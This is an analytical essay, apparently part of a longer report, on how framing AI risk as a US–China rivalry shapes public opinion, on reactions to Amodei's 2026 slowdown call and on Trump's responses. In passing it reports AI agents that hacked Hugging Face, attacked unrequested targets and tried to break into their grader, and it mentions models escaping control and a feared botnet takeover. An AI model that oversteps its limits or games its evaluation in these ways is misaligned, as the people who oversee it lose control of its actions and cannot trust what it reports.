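People who frame AI risk as a contest with China can argue that the frame gets results. An official uninterested in theories about superintelligence may still read a memo about attacks on the power grid. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The quote appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which argues that the race frame rests on misconceptions about China and damages international cooperation.

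The security risks are also real, as Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face hack showed. A foreign intelligence service could steal a model like Mythos or build its own. Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* compares the urgency of the contest between China and the United States to that of the nuclear arms race and the space race. Anyone who agrees would leave out part of the truth by warning about AI without mentioning other countries. Framing AI risk as a contest between nations also fits what the public already fears, since more Americans worry about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own.

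A speaker can also use rivalry to argue for restraint. A fourth version of the warning might read: "China could exploit flaws in the AI systems that run America's power grid. America should test those systems thoroughly before it relies on them." Khlaaf and West make roughly this argument about military AI. Protecting models from theft also helps a country both compete and reduce AI risk, because whoever steals a model could misuse it or lose control of it.

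Such a warning covers only part of the danger, however. American tests would protect Americans from American systems but not from a Chinese system that escaped control. Reducing that risk requires some cooperation with China, and the more successfully a speaker has presented China as the enemy, the harder cooperation is to defend. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao worries that officials who discuss AI only as a rivalry could miss one of the few subjects on which the two countries can still work together.

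### Support for leading and support for rules

Polls generally find that most people prefer safety to speed even when the question mentions China, which suggests that the race frame hasn't persuaded the public as it has officials. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which most American voters, when forced to choose, wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a March poll paid for by a coalition of artists and musicians campaigning for limits on AI. That funding is a reason to treat the result with some care, but a Fox News poll had pointed the same way in 2025.

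Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of US adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, while 22% considered it not too or not at all important. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to consider it extremely or very important (54% to 34%). Only 12% of adults thought the United States was ahead of China, and 36% thought China was ahead, so most of those who strongly wanted the United States to lead did not think it was ahead. Wanting the United States to lead is compatible with wanting strict rules on AI.

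Preferences outside the United States look similar. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including China. Respondents judged imaginary policies whose features varied at random, which showed how much each feature mattered to them. On average, they favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones.

In a Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults in spring 2025, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries were developing such weapons first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. Gallup's question didn't name China, despite the headline.

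This is not quite a framing effect, because a frame stresses one part of a situation and Gallup's second question described a different situation. People can consistently want no AI weapons in the world but want their own country to have them if its enemies do, and about 14% seem to hold that view. An AI warning that claims without support that China is already building something could therefore change which remedy people prefer more than any amount of patriotic language would.

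### Perceived risk and military AI in nine countries

In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units with no human involved. They also rated AI's benefits and risks for society.

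People who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted before collecting their data. After they accounted for respondents' other attitudes, each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.45 points for each extra point of perceived benefit. The association with risk is small but surprising, especially because it also held for the fully autonomous system, the use that people in every country liked least.

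Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may fear AI because it is powerful, expect other countries to build military AI anyway, and conclude that their own army needs it. These respondents would be thinking of AI as a race between nations. Jungherr and colleagues also suggest that people who see high risks may simply think AI is important. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations or show that worrying about AI leads people to support military AI.

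Other results from the same survey make the first explanation less convincing. People with the least faith in international rules were less keen on military AI than people who trusted those rules, the opposite of what we'd expect if fear of rivals were behind the association. Trust in China had no clear relationship with support for military AI in any of the nine countries. Distrust of Russia was associated with support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, as we'd expect, but only weakly.

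Some people give high ratings to most statements in a survey, which could also explain the small positive associations Jungherr and colleagues found between perceived risks, perceived benefits, faith in rules and support for military AI. The risk score averaged worries about jobs, manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives and threats to human existence, so someone could score fairly high without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

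### Experiments on messages about rivalry

A survey experiment from before ChatGPT, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, came closest to comparing the versions in the table at the start of this section. All of the American respondents read that analysts thought an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- a national security official urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead of China
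- Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed to the good of all humanity

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. The nationalist article changed their answers very little. Only Musk's article had a clear effect, reducing support for more investment in military AI by a reported 27%.

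The experiment could only measure the effect of saying more about an arms race, because even the people who saw no article had just read about one. Its result therefore doesn't prove that nationalist messages don't work. The articles also differed in both speaker and content. Musk and Hawking gave much the same warning, and the difference between their results could come from the speakers, from Hawking's appeal to humanity, or from chance.

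Respondents' support for arming against China was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with it (a correlation of −0.05), and many saw no conflict between the two. People who read Musk's article were more likely to treat them as alternatives. This suggests that speakers who want restraint have to explain the harm a race would do and can't assume that listeners will work it out.

Three very small tests tried to change people's views of cooperation, two of them by describing a vivid crisis. In the first, 42 members of an online community interested in AI risk estimated the chances of four agreements between the United States and China over the next century. Before answering, about half of them had to imagine being president and deciding whether to attack China because its AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Those people gave higher estimates for every agreement:

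| Agreement | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| A jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

Taken together, the differences were barely statistically significant. But respondents were predicting what governments would do, not saying what they themselves supported, and members of that community know far more about AI than most people.

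Two later tests, with 39 and 40 Americans, found no significant change in support for cooperation. One used the same kind of crisis, and the other asked people a series of questions about whom they would trust with superintelligent AI. The samples were too small for either result to be conclusive. With about 20 people in each group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.9 standard deviations, five times the difference that Bingaman and colleagues found between their hopeful and frightening sentences. Detecting a difference as small as theirs would take more than 500 people in each group. Support also had little room to rise, because average agreement that no single country should control superintelligent AI was already above 6 out of 7 at the start.

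In one of the later tests, the crisis did produce a striking difference, with 90% of conservatives but only 20% of liberals authorising the attack on China. The two groups still held much the same views on cooperation. The percentages are very rough because the test included so few people, but they fit the idea that a crisis changes what people will do in an emergency without changing their general principles.

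Larger experiments have studied rivalry between nations, but not warnings about AI. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States*, messages about the threat from China shifted the foreign policy preferences of Republicans and Democrats in the same direction, whoever delivered them. Supporters of the two parties disliked each other as much as before. If this carries over to AI, whether people accept a warning about China may depend less on who gives it than it does for a warning about extinction. That could explain why warnings about China appeal to people who want support from both parties.

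In the Oxford doctoral dissertation *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) found that people became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition from an adversary. The dissertation drew on surveys and natural experiments in Britain, Taiwan and Israel. Singer also found that Israelis still responded hawkishly to attacks after the Iron Dome missile defence system had made them much safer. Better protection against AI-enabled attacks might likewise fail to calm the public, though a rocket siren is probably much more frightening than news of a computer break-in.

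*International Competition and Technological Preferences*, by Zhang and Zu, reports a newer experiment, a pilot in which 199 Americans wanted the government to encourage a technology less if it was foreign. For an advanced technology, average support was 3.5 if the owner was domestic and 2.6 if it was a competitor. Foreign ownership caused a larger drop in support for advanced technologies than for ordinary ones, as we'd expect if people see a rival's capability as a threat. The comparison between friendly and competing countries is less reliable because the averages and the regression results appear to point in opposite directions. Zhang and Zu plan to survey 2,200 people in each of the United States and China.

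None of these experiments compares responses to the same AI warning with and without mention of a rival country. A researcher could test this on about 1,600 people, using the three versions at the start of this section and asking separately whether people believe the danger is real, how much it concerns them, and which remedy they prefer. Naming China would probably change people's preferred remedy more than their belief in the danger, but nobody has shown this.

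### The comparison with climate change

Climate campaigners tried a security frame long before AI campaigners did, partly to reach conservatives. Teresa Myers and colleagues tested it in *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012). In December 2010 they randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read a news article about climate change as a danger to the environment, to public health or to national security. They had already sorted the participants into six groups by their views on climate change, from alarmed to dismissive.

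The health article was the most likely to produce hope and other emotions that go with support for action. The security article seemed to anger some of the doubtful and dismissive readers whom campaigners had hoped to win over. These readers may have seen the appeal to security as an attempt to manipulate them with something they cared about. Myers and colleagues described the backlash as a possibility, not a firm finding. They also measured emotions, and a reader can be angry at an article and still believe it.

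AI campaigners who talk about security only to please conservatives may also seem insincere. The danger is probably smaller than it was for climate change, because views of AI risk are less partisan. In the Politico poll, majorities of both Trump and Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so rejecting the warning is part of fewer people's politics.

The climate experiment doesn't show whether a security frame would lead people to prefer faster AI development. Climate change doesn't involve a rival in the way AI does. An American who hears that rising seas threaten naval bases has no reason to want the United States to burn more coal than China, but one who hears that Chinese AI threatens the power grid may well want more American AI, since AI is also the obvious weapon against that threat. Evidence from climate change is therefore much less useful for predicting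 what people will want to do about a security warning than whether they will believe it.

### When the rival proposes the remedy

If two countries need an agreement to avoid a race, one of them has to suggest it, and people tend to rate a proposal lower when an adversary makes it. Psychologists call this **reactive devaluation**. In an experiment during the Cold War, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for both superpowers to cut their nuclear weapons drastically. The plan was always the same, but the researchers named different authors:

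| Supposed author | Thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly |
|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

The analysts serve as a neutral comparison, which Hovland and Weiss's experiment on Oppenheimer and *Pravda* lacked. Compared with the analysts, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36, so most of the gap between the two leaders came from distrust of the adversary rather than deference to the president.

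Some devaluation is reasonable, because a Soviet leader would hardly propose a plan that favoured the United States. But that probably can't explain a fall from 80% to 44%. If the percentages are read as chances, the figure for the analysts implies that 20% of possible plans favour the Soviet Union. Gorbachev would offer only those plans and the even-handed ones. For his plan to have a 44% chance of being even-handed, just 16% of all plans could be even-handed (16 / 36 ≈ 44%), and the other 64% would have to favour the United States. It would be odd to believe that about plans to cut both arsenals. Some pedestrians may have suspected a hidden catch or expected the Soviet Union to cheat, which would justify a larger discount.

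Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same pattern with real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated their own government's plan less favourably when they thought it was Palestinian. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan less favourably when they believed it came from the other side.

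Similar distrust exists over AI. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) surveyed people in the United States and China about who should govern the technology. In both countries, respondents trusted their own government most and the rival's least. An American is therefore likely to suspect a trick if Beijing proposes a joint slowdown, and a Chinese citizen is likely to suspect one if Washington does. They would have better grounds for suspicion than the pedestrians did, because it is harder for inspectors to check what a laboratory is training than to count missiles in silos.

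These experiments concern proposals, so they don't show that people disbelieve a rival's warnings. A warning can be more credible coming from a rival if giving it goes against the rival's interests. If Chinese officials announced that a Chinese model had escaped control, they would be admitting an embarrassing failure, and Americans would have good reason to believe them. Americans could believe the warning and still reject a treaty the same officials proposed, without contradicting themselves.

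Since 80% approved of the analysts' plan, a neutral author could probably avoid most of the loss of support. For AI, that might mean a group of scientists from several countries, provided that neither public sees them as working for the other side. People may also distrust a proposal from their own country's leader. Maoz and colleagues found that when a plan came from a dovish Israeli government, hawkish Israeli Jews thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while doves did not. American hawks could be similarly suspicious of a president who proposed limits on AI.

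## How Washington and Beijing received the September 2026 call for a slowdown

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and on the United States to seek China's cooperation. He also urged Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. He was warning of both a danger to all of humanity and a danger from a rival, and the replies show how badly that combination can be received. Both governments answered within two days, and neither wanted a slowdown.

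### What Amodei asked for

*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins with Jacob Coxon's announcement on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. The post had 172 million views by the time Mok wrote about it nine days later.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for his own alarm. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He was also worried by the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. They had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars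 of damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

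He was not asking anyone to stop training models. He said a pause had made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. But he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

People tend to find a speaker more persuasive after a change of mind, but Amodei had changed his mind only about the remedy. He had been warning about the danger for years, so the best new reason for a sceptic to believe him was the hack, which other people could investigate.

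The passages on China were much less conciliatory than the third step suggests. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. He called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which was also why he said a global slowdown would need its cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He hoped these measures would widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

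Amodei needed the chip controls to make the slowdown acceptable to Americans who worry about China. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and then work at half speed for two years, making 12 months' worth of progress. Chinese companies working at full speed would make 24 months' worth and catch up. The American lead stays at 12 months only if the controls also halve China's speed, and it grows only if they slow China further. If Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models, a slower America would slow them down too, and the controls wouldn't need to slow them as much.

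An American hawk could doubt that chip controls work as well as the plan assumed. A Chinese official had reason to object even if the plan worked perfectly, because it was meant to keep China behind.

### Beijing's first replies

In an editorial on 13 September, the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. As The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports, the newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to curb China's AI development, protect an American monopoly and shut China out of global rule-making.

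The next day a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that everyone should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a *Fortune* article, takes this as a rejection of the slowdown, and it may have been. But Amodei had warned about both AI and China, and Guo didn't say which warning he considered fearmongering. Since he mentioned it alongside confrontation and competition, he could have been objecting only to fear of China, not fear of AI.

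Chinese experts gave fuller answers in a *Global Times* report on People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models, which are challenging Anthropic on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, argued that once people believe AI will decide national security, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary firm, which raises its valuation.

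Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, called the plan contradictory because Amodei wanted to hold China back and also wanted its cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a similar problem more gently with the Associated Press. If the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

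Rivals can agree to limits on weapons while one restricts the other's access to technology. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the years when Washington and Moscow signed their main nuclear treaties. But those treaties set limits that left the two arsenals roughly equal, whereas Amodei proposed restraint together with a larger American lead.

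In the earlier example of two racing countries, each faced a 30% risk of disaster if both hurried and an 18% risk if both were careful, with 10 points of each figure coming from the chance of being dominated by the other. Suppose chip controls raise China's chance of being dominated to 20%. Its total risk is then 40% if both hurry and 28% if both are careful. A slowdown still cuts China's risk by 12 points, so refusing one because of the controls would be self-defeating. But if China can get the controls lifted by holding out, it compares a 28% risk under Amodei's plan with 30% in an equal race. It then has very little to lose by refusing and might get a better offer.

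Reactive devaluation, the tendency to rate a proposal lower because it comes from an adversary, explains less here than it did in the Cold War experiment. The pedestrians in that experiment judged the same even-handed plan attributed to different sources. Amodei had written that his plan would favour the United States, so a Chinese reader could object to it whoever had proposed it.

### Distrust that came before the essay

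Many Chinese readers already distrusted Anthropic. On 14 May the company had published a policy paper, *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*. In one scenario, the United States stays 12 to 24 months ahead of China and dominates the writing of the rules. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked the company for advising Washington to slow China down instead of arguing for dialogue. A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, meaning to train their own systems on the outputs of models such as Claude. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless.

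In the discounting formula, these readers already had a high q when they read the essay. They thought Amodei would call for restrictions on China whatever the facts about AI were, so they learned little about the danger when he did so again.

The distrust extended beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, that went viral after he published it on 13 September. Liu expected AI to match him at his specialist programming within a year. He had considered refusing to help, but concluded that other companies would carry on and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Yet he came to the opposite conclusion from Amodei, and wanted the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone. He compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before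 the Allies.

Liu Shengyu worries about job losses, a race that nobody can leave, and a few companies holding most of the power. Anthropic's staff make nearly the same point about the race when they defend building AI, arguing that competitors won't stop. But Liu rejects Anthropic as the solution, and Zhang reports that most of the comments on Liu's post supported him.

Zhang thinks that Chinese observers misread Amodei. When she explained his views to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years, the man could hardly believe they were so simple. Amodei prefers democracy to autocracy and expects AI to make countries far more powerful, so he wants democracies to have it first. In Zhang's account, analysts in Beijing look for explanations in balance sheets and opinion polls, and tend to miss how sincerely Americans can hold such beliefs. Chinese AI researchers had long assumed that they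 shared a project with their American colleagues, but were starting to see hostility to China as the only motive for the warnings.

If Zhang is right, these readers mistook a knowledge bias for a reporting bias. But correcting the mistake might not make Amodei much more popular in China. Readers who learned that he sincerely wants democracies to stay ahead of China would have less reason to think he is greedy, but they could reasonably expect him to keep asking for chip controls.

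### Warnings from inside China

Chinese officials and state media also warn about AI. The Associated Press noted that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for China to move faster in setting up a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), a November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, went much further. It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

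The minister's article is weaker evidence than the *Qiushi* essay. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official can use it to refer to machines escaping control, foreign spies or chatbots that say politically awkward things. A security minister also has an interest in persuading people that there are threats to manage. The *Qiushi* essay refers specifically to machines escaping control, one of the dangers Amodei described.

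The *Global Times* attacked Amodei but accepted part of his warning. Its editorial argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Five days later, the newspaper's *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) acknowledged "legitimate safety concerns around AI" but accused the American executives of using them to maintain their market dominance. Liu Shaoshan explained how fear raises a company's valuation, but added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

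The same discounting applies to Beijing's statements. A state newspaper would probably have attacked a call for chip controls whether or not China's leaders privately shared Amodei's fears, so the editorial is very weak evidence of what they believe. A warning in the Party's own journal is more informative because it doesn't serve as a rebuttal to an American. It still isn't conclusive, because a country that wants more say in writing global rules can also benefit from calling the danger global.

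### Did Beijing reject the risk, the speaker or the chip controls?

Disbelief in the risk is the least likely of the three explanations, because we wouldn't expect to read about loss of control in *Qiushi* if Chinese leaders thought it was a fantasy. Disbelief is still possible, since officials disagree with one another and the leadership may have become more worried between September and November.

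It is much harder to tell distrust of Amodei from dislike of what he wanted. A clean comparison would need four kinds of warning about the same danger, and Beijing's public replies cover only two of them:

| | With chip controls on China | Without chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| **American executive** | Amodei's essay: hostile reception | No clear case |
| **Chinese official or Party journal** | No case | Domestic warnings: published with approval |

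The two cases differ in speaker and demand, and either difference could explain the whole gap. They also differ in date and audience. The *Qiushi* essay came out after Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met, and its author was writing for Chinese readers.

The reactions only hint at whether the distrust came from who was speaking or from the restrictions the essay demanded. Liu Shengyu objected to who would own advanced AI, so he would presumably distrust Anthropic even if it had never mentioned chips. The *Global Times* also questioned the motives of Sam Altman, who had told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. That looks like distrust of American executives in general, but Altman had endorsed Amodei's essay, so Chinese critics could hold its demands against him too. Xiang Ligang and Lizzi Lee, by contrast, both concentrated on the restrictions.

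A researcher could test the missing combinations with a survey experiment in China that gives people the same warning from either an American executive or a Chinese scientist, with or without chip controls attached. The experiment would show how the Chinese public responds, and perhaps how Chinese engineers respond if enough of them took part, but not how the foreign ministry decides what to say.

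### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Trump first responded on 13 September, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers of AI and that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reports that on 21 September he said robots would not be attacking people any time soon. He has also called the alarm a "hoax".

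Trump disputes the danger when he says that people are exaggerating or calls the alarm a hoax, and he disputes the remedy, a slowdown, when he says that the winner of AI wins. The second argument is more useful to a politician because it can persuade people whom the first does not. A voter who thinks that AI might well be catastrophic can still be afraid of slowing down while China carries on.

As a reply to Amodei, though, the slogan assumes what he was disputing, because a country wins by building the most powerful AI only if it can control it. The slogan is a reasonable answer to someone worried about AI in Chinese hands, a worry Amodei shared. He told CBS News on 13 September that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

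Amodei's own argument therefore helped the case against his proposal. An American who agreed with him about a Chinese lead, but doubted that chip controls could preserve the American one, would have good reason to side with Trump. Amodei had written that pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", presumably to reassure such readers. It did not reassure Trump, and in Beijing the same sentence reads like an admission that the plan would keep the United States ahead. Both governments could use the language of rivalry to argue against a plan that depended on their cooperation.

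This language did not necessarily cause the failure, because Trump had played down such fears before and might have rejected a slowdown even if the call had never mentioned China. Opinion in Washington was also divided, since lawmakers had called for new AI rules after the Anthropic researchers' warnings.

Listeners who discount Amodei because he has something to sell have reason to consider the president's interests too. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) reports that Trump's accounts bought between $5 million and $25 million of Meta shares on 21 August. His political interest in a rising stock market is probably a stronger motive than those shares. Both interests make his reassurances less informative than those of someone with nothing at stake, though neither is evidence that AI is dangerous.

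### What the summit changed

Trump and Xi met in Washington less than two weeks later. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes a summit with more pomp than substance, though the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on communications for military crises. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, but the two countries did not agree to slow down.

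The channel is a small piece of cooperation. Trump had called the concerns exaggerated, yet he agreed to prepare for incidents serious enough to need a call to Beijing. China agreed to cooperate on safety with the government that restricts its access to chips, so the restrictions don't rule out all cooperation. They may still rule out cooperation that requires giving up progress in AI, as a slowdown would but the channel does not.

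Four days after the summit, on 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators in his plan. Washington had adopted something like the first and least demanding part of that plan, in voluntary form, while Trump kept rejecting the part that would have slowed AI development.

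The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had turned down calls for the United States and China to work together on AI safety, despite the progress at the summit.

Trump also tried to rename the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order, signed the same day as the accord, that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said Xi had agreed to the new name. On 8 October Trump posted that anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" is "THE ENEMY!"

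The new name is itself a frame, since it stresses the technology's power and drops a word that had become unpopular. Novaknown cites an Axios report that Trump and the companies' chief executives were trying to "shed AI's toxic branding". The name could also cause confusion. Campaigners use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human, and some of them want to ban it. If the government uses nearly the same word for today's chatbots, a voter who hears about a ban on superintelligence may think it would cover the chatbot that helps their children with homework. Pollsters will have a similar problem, because a question about "super intelligence" may not measure the same opinion as last year's question about AI.

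In November Trump made larger claims for AI but did not become more cautious about it. Porter (2026), in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*, reports that he praised the riches AI would bring, in the week of the midterm elections and amid growing local opposition. Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, notes that he had also started to speak of "superior intelligence" and to present himself as its indispensable guardian, which develops his September remark about a strong and smart president. The need for a guardian implies some danger, so Trump seems to concede a little of the warning, but he offers himself as the remedy and asks nothing of the companies.

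Amodei held his position on chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) applauded the White House for the incident channel with China. His third step in September had been to try to coordinate with "authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible". He now described that step as working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He sounds more willing to name China as a partner, but just as firm about the demand that had angered Beijing. He also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so the Chinese critics who had called him contradictory could have made the same criticism again.

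### How party leaders move opinion

American voters still had to decide whether to accept the warning, and their president's position gave them a cue. A **partisan cue** is a signal of where a person's party or its leader stands, which the person uses to form their own opinion. Following one can be sensible, since someone with no time to study banking law may do quite well by copying a party they usually agree with.

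Republicans and their leaders mostly agree, so when both oppose a tax, researchers cannot tell who is following whom. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope got around this problem in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) by asking about issues on which Trump had at various times taken both conservative and liberal positions. They could truthfully tell some survey respondents that he supported a conservative policy and others that he supported a liberal one, then compare both groups with respondents who heard nothing about his views.

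Many Republicans moved toward whichever position Trump had taken. Those most likely to follow him were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. The result for conservatives is striking because people with firm conservative principles should have resisted a liberal position, whoever took it.

This evidence suggests that a president should be able to sway public opinion on AI easily, because the subject is complicated and few voters rank it among their main concerns. If Republicans took their opinions on AI from Trump, many would probably have concluded by late September that the danger was exaggerated and that beating China mattered most.

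### What voters said after Trump had spoken

The polls show little sign of this. A survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, two days after Trump's first remarks, found that 73% of Republicans put safety first. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, from the last week of September, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 prioritized keeping AI under human control, while under half prioritized competing with China. Most Americans in a September CBS News poll wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and 68% in a poll cited by Novaknown backed a bill to slow it down. Most Trump voters in the Politico poll also took the danger itself seriously.

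Republicans who wanted safety could still care about competing with China. In a Pew Research Center poll from earlier in the year, 54% of Republicans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. If that figure and the 73% who put safety first applied to the same group, at least 27% of the group held both views. They could agree with Trump that the country should win but disagree with him about how careful it should be.

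None of these polls can show what effect Trump's remarks had, because nobody knows how the same Republicans would have answered if he had said nothing. The share who put safety first might still have been 73%, or it might have been 80%, in which case his remarks lowered it by seven percentage points.

A poll taken so soon would also be likely to miss an effect. Suppose 3 in 10 Republicans had heard Trump's remarks by 16 September, and that hearing them lowered the share who put safety first by 15 points. The share among all Republicans would fall by only 4.5 points. If the survey included about 400 Republicans, the margin of error for that group would be 4.4 points. Even if an identical survey from the week before were available for comparison, the margin of error on the change would be 6.2 points, so the poll could easily miss a large effect among those who heard the remarks.

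Steady national totals are no better as evidence. The share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast barely changed between February and September, but Republicans may have moved toward Trump's position while Democrats moved away from it. If the parties are equally large, a 10-point fall among Republicans and a 10-point rise among Democrats would leave the total unchanged. Only figures for each party, from the same question asked before and after, would show such shifts.

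The cue might also really have been weak. Barber and Pope told people Trump's position and asked for theirs straight away, with no one contradicting him. Outside a survey, Republicans were also hearing about the hacks, Coxon and Elon Musk, whom many of them like and who had endorsed Amodei's call. Some had a data centre going up near their homes, and people with their own reasons to worry depend less on politicians for their opinions.

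Trump also sent mixed signals. He said that whoever wins AI wins, but he agreed with Xi on a channel for AI incidents and signed an accord with the companies on safety controls, so a loyal Republican could find support for either side in his record.

Trump's mixed statements would let researchers repeat Barber and Pope's experiment on AI without deceiving anyone. They could tell one group of Republicans that Trump wants to beat China and thinks the dangers are exaggerated, tell another that he agreed with China's president to prepare for AI incidents, and tell a third nothing. They would then ask everyone how likely an AI catastrophe is and, separately, whether development should slow down. If only the answers about a slowdown differed between the groups, Trump's words would be affecting Republicans' support for a slowdown but not how dangerous they think AI is.

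## How rapport and shared identity affect a warning's reception

Campaigners whose warnings about AI meet with suspicion often try to build rapport with their audience. Rapport can mean any of three things here, and each can backfire by looking like manipulation.

Listeners tend to assume that a speaker who shares their party, religion, profession, nationality or other identity has less reason to mislead them, which lowers q in the discounting formula. The Minnesota truck driver would have this advantage at a truck stop. But q rises again if listeners suspect that a campaign recruited the speaker for being like them.

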